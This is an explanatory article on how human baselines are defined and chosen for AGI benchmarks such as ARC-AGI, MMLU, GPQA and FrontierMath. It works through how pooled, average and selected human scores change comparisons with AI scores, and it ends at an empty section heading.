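# Human baselines in AGI benchmarks: what a score means when people fail the test

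## What is a human baseline, and why do definitions of AGI depend on one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could handle the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike a system built for one job such as chess. Researchers have no direct measure of it, so they compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

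A raw score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. A model that gets 60% on a new set of puzzles may have failed ones that children find easy, or it may have outscored most mathematics professors. Claims that a model has reached or passed "human level" rest on this comparison, which is often weak. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the gap between people and models reliably.

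### Which human, and under what conditions?

"As capable as a human" is an incomplete standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, at which tasks, and with what access and effort. These choices largely determine whether a system meets the standard.

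A human baseline can vary widely depending on who takes the test. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports a small trial in which university students attempted 20 problems drawn at random from the benchmark. One participant, who does not like mathematics, solved 8 (40%). Another, who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solved 18 (90%) and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips. The paper adds that an expert with enough time would in theory score 100%. A model that scores 70% is therefore well ahead of one participant and well behind the other. These are rough numbers from very few people, and a larger sample would make each figure more precise, but the figures would still differ.

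A human baseline also depends on how much time people have and which tools they can use. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people. Its participants usually spent a minute or two on each task, with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), the tasks involve building software for a simulated business user. Two people attempted each task under a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. The AI system being tested did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. This baseline is useful for comparing the system with a working programmer today, but it measures the performance of people who had a capable AI available.

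Some researchers report more than one human score. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI's scores on International Olympiad in Informatics tasks with the average for all contestants and the average for gold medalists, who are roughly the top twelfth. Countries select their contestants, so even the lower average is far above what most adults would manage. Contestants have five hours for three tasks and keep their best result on each part of a task across all their submissions, while the AI gets a single submission. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, describes its human participants as separate teams, ranging from computer science students with olympiad experience to five researchers with doctorates.

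*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to justify any human figure that is neither the mean nor the same statistic as the model's.

### One set of answers, several human scores

Suppose five people attempt the same five tasks, and exactly two of them solve each task.

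| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 3 |
| Ben | solved | – | – | solved | – | 2 |
| Chen | – | solved | – | – | solved | 2 |
| Dana | – | – | solved | solved | – | 2 |
| Eli | – | – | – | – | solved | 1 |

There are 25 attempts and 10 successes, so the average score is 40%. The median, the score of the person in the middle, is two out of five, or 40%. Ana has the highest score, 60%. The pooled score, the share of tasks that at least one member of the group solved, is 100%. If a task counts only when a strict majority of the group solved it, meaning at least three of the five people, the group scores zero.

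Now an AI takes the same test and solves three tasks.

| Human figure | Value | An AI at 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40% | above humans |
| Median person | 40% | above humans |
| Best person | 60% | level with humans |
| Pooled score | 100% | below humans |
| Tasks a strict majority solved | 0% | above humans |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same answers, so a developer selling a product and a sceptic could each cite the row that suits them without saying anything false.

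The pooled score deserves the most suspicion because it depends on how many people the researchers recruit. Another participant can raise it but never lower it, whereas the average can move either way. The best individual score has the same problem to a lesser degree. A pooled score of 100% does establish solvability, meaning that some people can solve each task, which rules out broken or impossible tasks. But the score would also be 100% if only two people in five thousand had solved each one. The 100% human score given for the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles is a pooled score. A fair comparison would pool AI attempts too, giving credit for any task that at least one attempt got right.

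Real baselines show the same spread. *Humanity's First Exam* gave each of 315 candidate tasks to four people. The average person was right 80.3% of the time. At least three of the four people were right on 79.7% of the tasks, but all four were right on only 50.5%. The paper then dropped every task that fewer than three people had solved and trimmed the set further to 136. The average on the remaining tasks was 90.8%. This is a reasonable way to choose tasks for a benchmark of things people find easy, but it means that the final human score partly reflects the selection.

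### Four ways for people to fail

"Humans fail this test too" is a common reply when an AI does badly. It can describe four quite different situations.

On some tasks, most people fail but a fair number pass. In the example, three out of five people fail each task. Because most people also fail, an AI's failure on such a task shows nothing about whether it matches a typical adult, though it may show that the AI falls short of people who are good at the task.

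Experts also fail outside their own field. An eminent cardiologist would probably do no better at olympiad programming than anyone else. *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that any given person is poor or unremarkable at nearly everything and excels in only a few areas. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by ranking a system only against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The comparison group therefore changes from one task to the next, and a system that reached the middle of every group would have a range of skills that few people, if any, possess.

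No single person passes a broad enough test, although a group does. Ana and her four colleagues can do everything between them, but none of them gets past 60% alone. An exam with questions from dozens of specialties has the same structure on a larger scale. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly sets the standard at matching a well-educated adult, not "a superhuman aggregate" of what all such adults know. By that definition, an AI could fail the broad exam and still be an AGI.

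Finally, there are questions that nobody has answered yet, such as open problems in mathematics. The average, best and pooled human scores on these are all zero, and there is no answer key, so graders need another way to check solutions. An AI that fails such a question ties with every human, while one that solves it is ahead of them all on that question. The human score is zero only as of a given date and may rise, because people are still working on these problems.

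### Three anchors

A definition of AGI needs a human standard to compare against, and three are common. The typical adult is the person with the median score in a stated population. The domain expert has advanced training in the field a task comes from. The idealized human is a standard no actual person meets, such as matching the best human in every field, or achieving whatever a human mind could with unlimited training and time.

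Published definitions tend to be close to one of these but don't match it exactly. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. That is close to the typical adult but leaves out everyone with less schooling. The sample would get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and the researchers would then compare the AI with the full distribution of human scores. This is more informative than a single baseline number because it shows whether the system passes the median, the 99th percentile or neither. Burnell and colleagues mention the sample's highest score as a stricter bar, but warn that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

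A definition of AGI has to specify what a system must match, as well as which humans it is compared with. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Although the human baseline was the same throughout, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and not under those based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

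### Where the term came from

Definitions of AGI have left the human baseline partly unspecified from the start. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. The paper's examples include managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Hardly anyone does all of that, so the human in this early definition is something like an entire workforce. Gubrud also argued that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because it would not tire and its owners could copy it without a 20-year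 education.

Gubrud's paper had little influence on later use of the term. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI" and asking friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. The term was in use by August 2002, when Voss (2002) used it in *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

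Goertzel liked that the term "AGI" echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real intelligence is totally general. The book's description of AGI, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, requires self-understanding, self-control and the ability to solve varied and unfamiliar problems, but does not mention people. Legg and Goertzel popularized a version with an explicit human comparison, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues object that this leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

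### Early tests, and who would fail them

People proposed tests for such a machine before the term "AGI" existed. In 1950, Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless" to discuss (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*) and proposed an imitation game instead. In one later version, the expected rules for the top Loebner Prize required a program to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures. The standard is ordinary human conversation, so most adults should pass.

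Most adults would also pass the coffee test, which requires a machine to go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. Goertzel and others adapted it from a remark by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. But Goertzel's "robot college student" test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree, which many adults have never done, some because they lacked money or opportunity and some because they could not do the work. A degree may also mean less when a machine earns it. Ernest Davis, in work for the OECD, points out that the designers of human tests wanted to tell people apart and assumed that anyone taking the test shares the basic features of human intelligence.

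The hardest of the early proposals was the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, presented alongside Turing's test in his lecture slides. It would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of 22 occupations, including dishwasher, paralegal, computer programmer, geographer and marriage counselor. Some are open to almost anyone, while others take years of training. A versatile person who could do eight of the 22 would score 36%.

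Nilsson expected colleagues to call the test too difficult and answered that "After all, humans do all of those things." Humans do them collectively, as Ana's group solves all five tasks. MIRI calls the test a bit "unfair" because it doubts that any single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. It still defends the test, but with an idealized person as the baseline instead of a group, suggesting that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they spent an entire lifetime training for each one.

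In 2005, Nilsson argued for a less demanding standard: systems that could be taught any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than systems already able to do them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) adopted this as a working goal. An ordinary adult does much better by this standard, since most people could learn many of the 22 jobs, though probably not all. Adams and colleagues settled for a broad goal of this sort because people differ so much, from one another and from one subject to the next, that they thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was practically impossible.

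## How can a test that most people fail be reported as 100% solvable by humans?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reports that people can solve 100% of the second and third versions. Yet in its own studies, about half of people's attempts at these puzzles failed. Both figures can be right because the 100% combines different people's results, while the failure rate counts each attempt separately.

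### ARC-AGI-1: one tester's 98%

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, published the first version in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge.

The human score usually cited for this version is 98%. This matches the higher score in a two-person trial described in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's contest. One person scored 97% on the private evaluation tasks and the other 98%, and between them they solved every task. Two people are too few to represent people in general, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) concede in *ARC-AGI-2* that the first version never had an official human baseline collected under consistent conditions.

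*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study, reported much lower scores. It recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five tasks each. On the public evaluation set, people solved an average of 47.8% of tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. About a third of the participants solved every task they tried, and one in six solved none. Because many dropped out partway, LeGris and colleagues put the plausible range for the three-attempt average at 55.9% to 68.9%. Even so, 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who saw them.

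These two studies used different tasks. Chollet and colleagues note that the public evaluation set has generally proved easier than the private one, so the crowd workers would probably have scored below 64% on the private tasks, almost all of which the two testers solved.

In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed both kinds of figure, with 98% for a "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 64.2% for a "Human panel (average)". An early version of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, so it outscored people on one measure but not the other. The labels were also imprecise. According to ARC Prize's notes, all the scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% is the three-attempt average. The notes also say the human scores for version 1 come from the public set, which is not the set the two testers took. For 97.8% of tasks in the public set, at least one crowd worker found the solution within two attempts, which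 also rounds to 98%. The 98% could therefore be one person's score or a pooled score, and neither fits the label "at least 2 humans".

### ARC-AGI-2: at least two solvers per task

The same announcement launched the second version with a human score of 100%, and described the new tasks as keeping "the same relative ease for humans". The new tasks were harder for people, although the rise from 98% to 100% suggests they were slightly easier. Chollet and colleagues write that people could solve many version 1 tasks almost instantly, whereas every version 2 task takes some deliberate thought, with an average completion time of 2.7 minutes.

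The 100% came from a selection rule. ARC Prize paid 407 people $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they got right. About nine or ten people attempted each task on average, according to ARC Prize's post on the study, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the foundation kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved within two attempts. A person counted as a solver after getting one test grid right, even though about a third of the candidate tasks had more than one.

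*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reproduces a February 2026 leaderboard that explains the panel's 100% as "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it". This understates the panel's performance, because only about ten people tried any given task, and two solvers out of ten is a far better result than two out of 400.

How did an ordinary participant do? There are several published answers:

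| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Successful attempts, aggregated by task, after selection |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids, after selection |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all test grids, including those later dropped |
| 60% | "Human panel (average)" in the March 2025 announcement |
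| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private set |

The outside estimate comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, and covers the semi-private evaluation set, the 120 hidden tasks on which ARC Prize scores commercial models. Based on a chart in the technical paper, the post puts the average number of people who solved each task at about 4.8. That is a success rate of 53% if nine people tried each task, or 48% if ten did.

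The 75% appears to be higher mainly because it includes easier tasks. ARC Prize put tasks that most people solved easily into a public training set, which it does not use for scoring AI. According to the post, about 6.4 people solved each task in that set on average, and these tasks dominate the 75% figure. If so, 75% is the wrong human baseline for an AI's score on the semi-private set.

The 60% figure is more accurate. ARC Prize's notes give it for the semi-private set, and 4.8 solvers per task is exactly 60% if an average of eight people tried each one, which is possible because Chollet and colleagues report between two and ten people per task. The figure also dates from March 2025, and testing continued until May. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that participants solved the tasks that count 48% to 60% of the time. They might have done better with different incentives, because someone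 with 90 minutes and $5 per solved task earns more by skipping hard tasks than by persisting with them.

When AI caught up with people depends on which human score one uses. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with extra software that repeatedly refined its answers scored 54% in late 2025, already above the outside estimate. Land's system reached 72.9% by February 2026, above the 60% as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in the contest whose results came out in December 2026, still below the panel's 100%.

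### What a two-person filter lets through

A task can pass the two-solver rule even when very few people can solve it. Suppose one person in nine can solve a task, and nine people try it. The chance that all nine fail is (8/9)⁹, or 34.6%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸, or 39.0%. That leaves a 26.4% chance that two or more succeed, in which case the task goes into the benchmark as human-solvable.

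| Share of people who can solve the task | Chance that at least two of nine do |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 33% | 86% |
| 50% | 98% |

The filter removes most of the very hard tasks and almost always keeps those that half of people can solve. Whether it keeps a task between these two levels of difficulty depends a good deal on chance.

Selecting tasks this way also overstates how well people do. Among tasks that one person in nine can solve, those that pass are solved by an average of about 2.3 out of nine participants, or 26%, when the true rate is 11%. A new group would do worse on these tasks than the group used to select them. Averages calculated after selection, such as the 75% and 66% above, are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

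This matters more if the original pool contained many very hard tasks. By the forum post's reading of the same chart, more than 300 candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 failed, so the designers were evidently producing plenty of tasks that few people could do. The narrow claim of solvability still holds, since two people solved each task, at least in part.

### ARC-AGI-3: what happened when people played

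The third version, launched in March 2026, replaced the static grids with 135 small turn-based games, which ARC Prize calls environments. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work out both by trying things, and then complete a series of levels that build on one another. ARC Prize made 25 of the games public and kept the other 110 back for testing AI.

The human study took place at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants were members of the general public, and the ARC Prize Foundation did not tell them that the games had anything to do with AI. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. They got one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a hard cutoff at 30. They could restart the current level but not replay earlier ones. The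 average participant got through about nine games.

Developers submitted 414 candidate games to this process, and participants made 2,893 attempts at them. A game was eligible only if at least two of about ten people completed every level. With ten players, a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing, as in the earlier example. Developers could revise and resubmit a game that failed, which gave hard games another chance.

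The technical paper lists 486 participants, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458, and a later post rounds to "approximately 500". The 28 extra people in the first count may be those whose sessions ARC Prize excluded because they rushed through the games with little effort, or the two counts may have been made on different dates. The difference is too small to change any of the results here.

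ARC Prize published the number of plays and full solves for each of the 25 public games. In total, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Everyone who tried r11l, the easiest game, finished it, but only two of 14 players finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed to finish. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier than the private ones that AI systems are tested on, so the completion rate on the private games is probably lower.

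A full solve is a demanding standard, though, and many who missed it came close. In lf52, four people completed all ten levels and another four completed nine. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels.

### How the action-efficiency score works

On the first two versions, an AI's score was the share of tasks it got right. On the third, the score also depends on how many moves the AI needed. ARC Prize regards the number of moves as a measure of how efficiently a player learns, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty.

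ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human baseline (a number of moves) by the number of moves the AI used and squaring the result. In its scoring guide's example, the baseline is 10 moves, so an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The last case should not arise in official testing, because ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the baseline. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and an uncompleted level scores zero.

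Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. Here is an AI that finishes all five levels but gets less efficient as it goes:

| Level | Human baseline | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2/15 | 13.3% |
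| 3 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 4/15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 6.25% | 5/15 | 2.1% |

It scores 34% for a game that, on the public evidence, most people would not finish at all.

A level can score at most 115%, however few moves the AI needs. (The formula in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of both documents gives 115%.) A whole game can score at most 100%. If the AI doesn't finish the game, its score can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed, so an AI that completes four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The overall score is the average across games.

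Under the current caps, an AI can score 100% on a game without matching the human baseline on every level, because a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. ARC Prize's explanation that 100% means the AI matched or beat the baseline on every level therefore isn't quite right. For example, an AI could take twice the baseline number of moves on the first of five levels, score 25% there, reach 115% on the other four, and still get 100% for the game.

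Under the same rules, the average player scores at most 67% on five of the public games, compared with the 100% that stands for humans. These five games had exactly ten plays each, and ARC Prize lists how many levels every player completed in them. The 67% comes from applying the weights to those results, before any deduction for using more moves than the baseline. People finished 28 of the 50 plays of these games, which is better than they did on the public set as a whole.

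### Whose moves set the baseline?

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the upper median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes, both based on seeing the rules in use. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, and because the baseline was so tight, that bad luck largely determined the player's score. Some players also beat the baseline comfortably on nearly every level but scored below 100% overall because of one poor level. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

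The new baseline is more typical than the old one, but it is the median of only the people who succeeded. Suppose ten people try a level, and five complete it in 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 moves. The old baseline would be 25 moves, and the new one is 30. If ARC Prize ranked all ten people, with those who failed at the bottom, the upper median would be the person in sixth place, who never finished. An AI that took 60 moves would do better than half the group, but it would score (30/60)², or 25%.

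This effect grows over the course of a game. Nearly everyone may complete the first level, so its baseline includes weak players. By the last level, which carries the most weight, only the strongest players are left.

The April change makes no difference when only two or three people finish a level, because the upper median is then still the second-best player. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level.

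### AI scores: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best of four leading models | below 1% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The four models tested at launch scored between 0.00% and 0.37% under the original rules, and between 0.1% and 0.5% in the April version of the technical paper. The next releases were no better. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz was surprised that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

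The columns on the right differ in the harness, the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and way of acting. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features the developer built for its own models. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, OpenAI objected that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it used a standardized setup without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

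The results strongly supported OpenAI's objection. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the better run cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the adapter. ARC Prize now publishes both results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, including TNW's own, because the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for a few months.

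TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Faisal notes that it used a provider adapter. The 70.3% on the standard setup is an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### Did ARC Prize build the metric to favour people?

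Critics of ARC-AGI-3 say its rules produced the headline result of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI. The selection filter guarantees that humans get 100%, since any game they cannot solve is dropped or revised. AI systems are scored on a different and harsher measure, with a squared penalty, extra weight on the hardest levels and little credit for beating the baseline. The Decoder also noted at launch that the two scores were not on the same scale.

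The arithmetic supports much of this. An AI that completed only the first level of every five-level game, taking four times as many moves as the baseline, would have completed 20% of all levels. Squaring its 25% efficiency would give it 6.25% for each of those levels, and the 1/15 weight would reduce its total to 0.42%, about what the launch models scored. The average player on the public games would not get 100% under these rules either.

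ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from trial and error. Without squaring, an AI that needs twice as many moves as a person would still get half marks. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first by chance. The cap stops an exploit, such as finishing a 20-move level in two moves, from outweighing the rest of the game. These rules are sensible for a score meant to show when AI plays as efficiently as a capable person, but they don't justify putting that score next to a human 100% that ARC Prize arrived at in another way.

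The rules exaggerated the gap at launch in March 2026, but people were also ahead by a plain count of finished games. A completed game scores at least 4%, so a model averaging 0.5% over the 55 semi-private games can have finished at most six of them, or 11%. People finished 42% of their plays on the public games, and the filter kept a private game only if at least two of about ten players finished it.

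The argument over harnesses is harder to settle. ARC Prize kept custom software off its official leaderboard, arguing that the scores would reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it. There was some evidence for this in a harness that researchers at Duke University built around a few public games, which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Chollet argued that ordinary people manage without task-specific help, so a true AGI should too. But a general memory feature is different from a hand-written strategy for these games. The human participants kept their memories from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage. The adapter result seems fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard result is better for comparing models from different companies.

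AI topped the metric within eight months, which is also evidence against the claim that it was rigged against AI. At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Since that baseline is the median of people who completed the level, the typical participant is further behind Astra than "human parity" suggests. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledged that this had not happened.

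ARC-AGI-3 is now close to saturation, the point at which leading systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates them. ARC Prize said from the start that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated this when it published Astra's results. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

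## What does a score mean on a test that no single person can pass?

The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to be easy for people. Other benchmarks collect such specialized questions from so many fields that no single person could answer most of them. The human score reported for such a test may come from experts who answered only questions in their own subject, from the combined results of several teams, or from an estimate. Humanity's Last Exam, the best known of these tests, has no human score for the whole exam.

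### Expert scores on MMLU and GPQA

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test from 2020, covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and clinical medicine. The human scores usually cited are 34.5% for crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 89.8% for experts. Each question has four options, so guessing would earn about 25%.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a collection of published human scores, lists MMLU's 89.8% expert score as an estimate by the benchmark's authors, not a result that any group of experts achieved. The estimate uses the score of a 95th-percentile candidate where the questions came from a real exam, and an educated guess elsewhere. The 89.8% therefore describes dozens of hypothetical strong candidates, each tested in their own subject. A model that scores 90%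 across all 57 subjects has matched that group and would easily beat any one member of it on the full test.

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was an improvement because experts actually took it. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 81.2% on its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. People with similar training in other fields scored 21.9%, even though they could search the web.

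Question selection affected both figures. GPQA's Diamond subset consists of questions that its expert checkers agreed on and most of the non-experts got wrong. That explains how highly educated people with web access could score below the 25% expected from guessing. It also inflates the experts' score. When OpenAI later recruited its own PhD-level experts, they scored 69.7%. Differences between the two groups may explain some of that drop, but a new group should score lower than the one used to choose the questions, as with ARC-AGI-2.

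Neither MMLU nor GPQA Diamond is much use for comparing leading models now. These models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026 because the test was saturated.

### FrontierMath: forty people, 23 problems

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 for about forty people, a mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or ask anyone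 outside the team.

Epoch AI picked problems to suit the participants. Seven were "general" problems that a strong undergraduate could follow, and 16 were "advanced" problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI paid each participant outside the top three teams $150 and awarded prizes of up to $1,000.

The eight teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. Together, they solved eight problems, or 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved five, or 22%, and at least one team also solved each of those five.

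These scores don't carry over directly to the full benchmark, because the competition had a much larger share of research-level problems. Epoch AI therefore worked out the success rate at each level of difficulty and weighted it by that level's share of the full benchmark. This raised the average team score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%.

| Level | Problems in the competition | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark | What one solved problem adds after reweighting |
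|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5.0 points |
| Tier 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 points |
| Tier 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 points |

The reweighted scores in the last column depend heavily on a few problems. Before reweighting, each problem was worth 4.3 points. Afterwards, the three Tier 2 problems represent 40% of the benchmark, so each is worth 13.3 points. The only plausible breakdown that gives 52% is that the teams together solved all four Tier 1 problems, two of the three in Tier 2 and two of the 16 in Tier 3 (20 + 26.7 + 5 = 51.7%). If they had missed one more Tier 2 problem, the total would have been about 38%.

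Epoch AI also doubted the method because the same calculation gives o4-mini 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. The competition's easier problems may have been unusually easy for their tier. If reweighting inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the 30% should be about 15% and the 52% about 27%.

### Which FrontierMath figure is the human baseline?

The 19% best fits the term "human baseline" because it is the average score of a stated group on stated problems under stated conditions. The 35% pools eight attempts, so a fair comparison would give o4-mini eight attempts too. The 30% and 52% are projected scores on problems that the participants never saw.

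Epoch AI suggested that the most informative baseline for the full benchmark was somewhere between 30% and 50%, above the team average of 19%. It had a sound reason to go higher, since no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects and better-balanced teams would probably have scored more. But that is a reason to test such teams, and the projected range is too uncertain to substitute for their results.

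The 19% is a team score, and the competition gives no score for one person working alone. Each team had about 20 person-hours in total, or a little under one per problem, for problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem. The score is a baseline for a mixed team with little time, and is weak evidence of what a specialist could do in a week.

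The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists FrontierMath's 35% as the score of a "Committee of Domain Experts", but it defines a committee's score as a majority vote or the average of several teams. By that definition, the score should be 19%. The "Domain Experts" label is also questionable, because many of the participants were undergraduates.

The choice of human baseline mattered in 2025, when o4-mini's 22% was above one human score and below another. It matters much less now. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's newer Tier 4, which is harder than anything in the competition. Every human score from the competition is far below that. However, OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's original 300 questions and has the solutions to all but 50 of them, as Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.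 Still, AI systems have also solved open mathematics problems, for which nobody had a solution to share.

### Humanity's Last Exam has no human score

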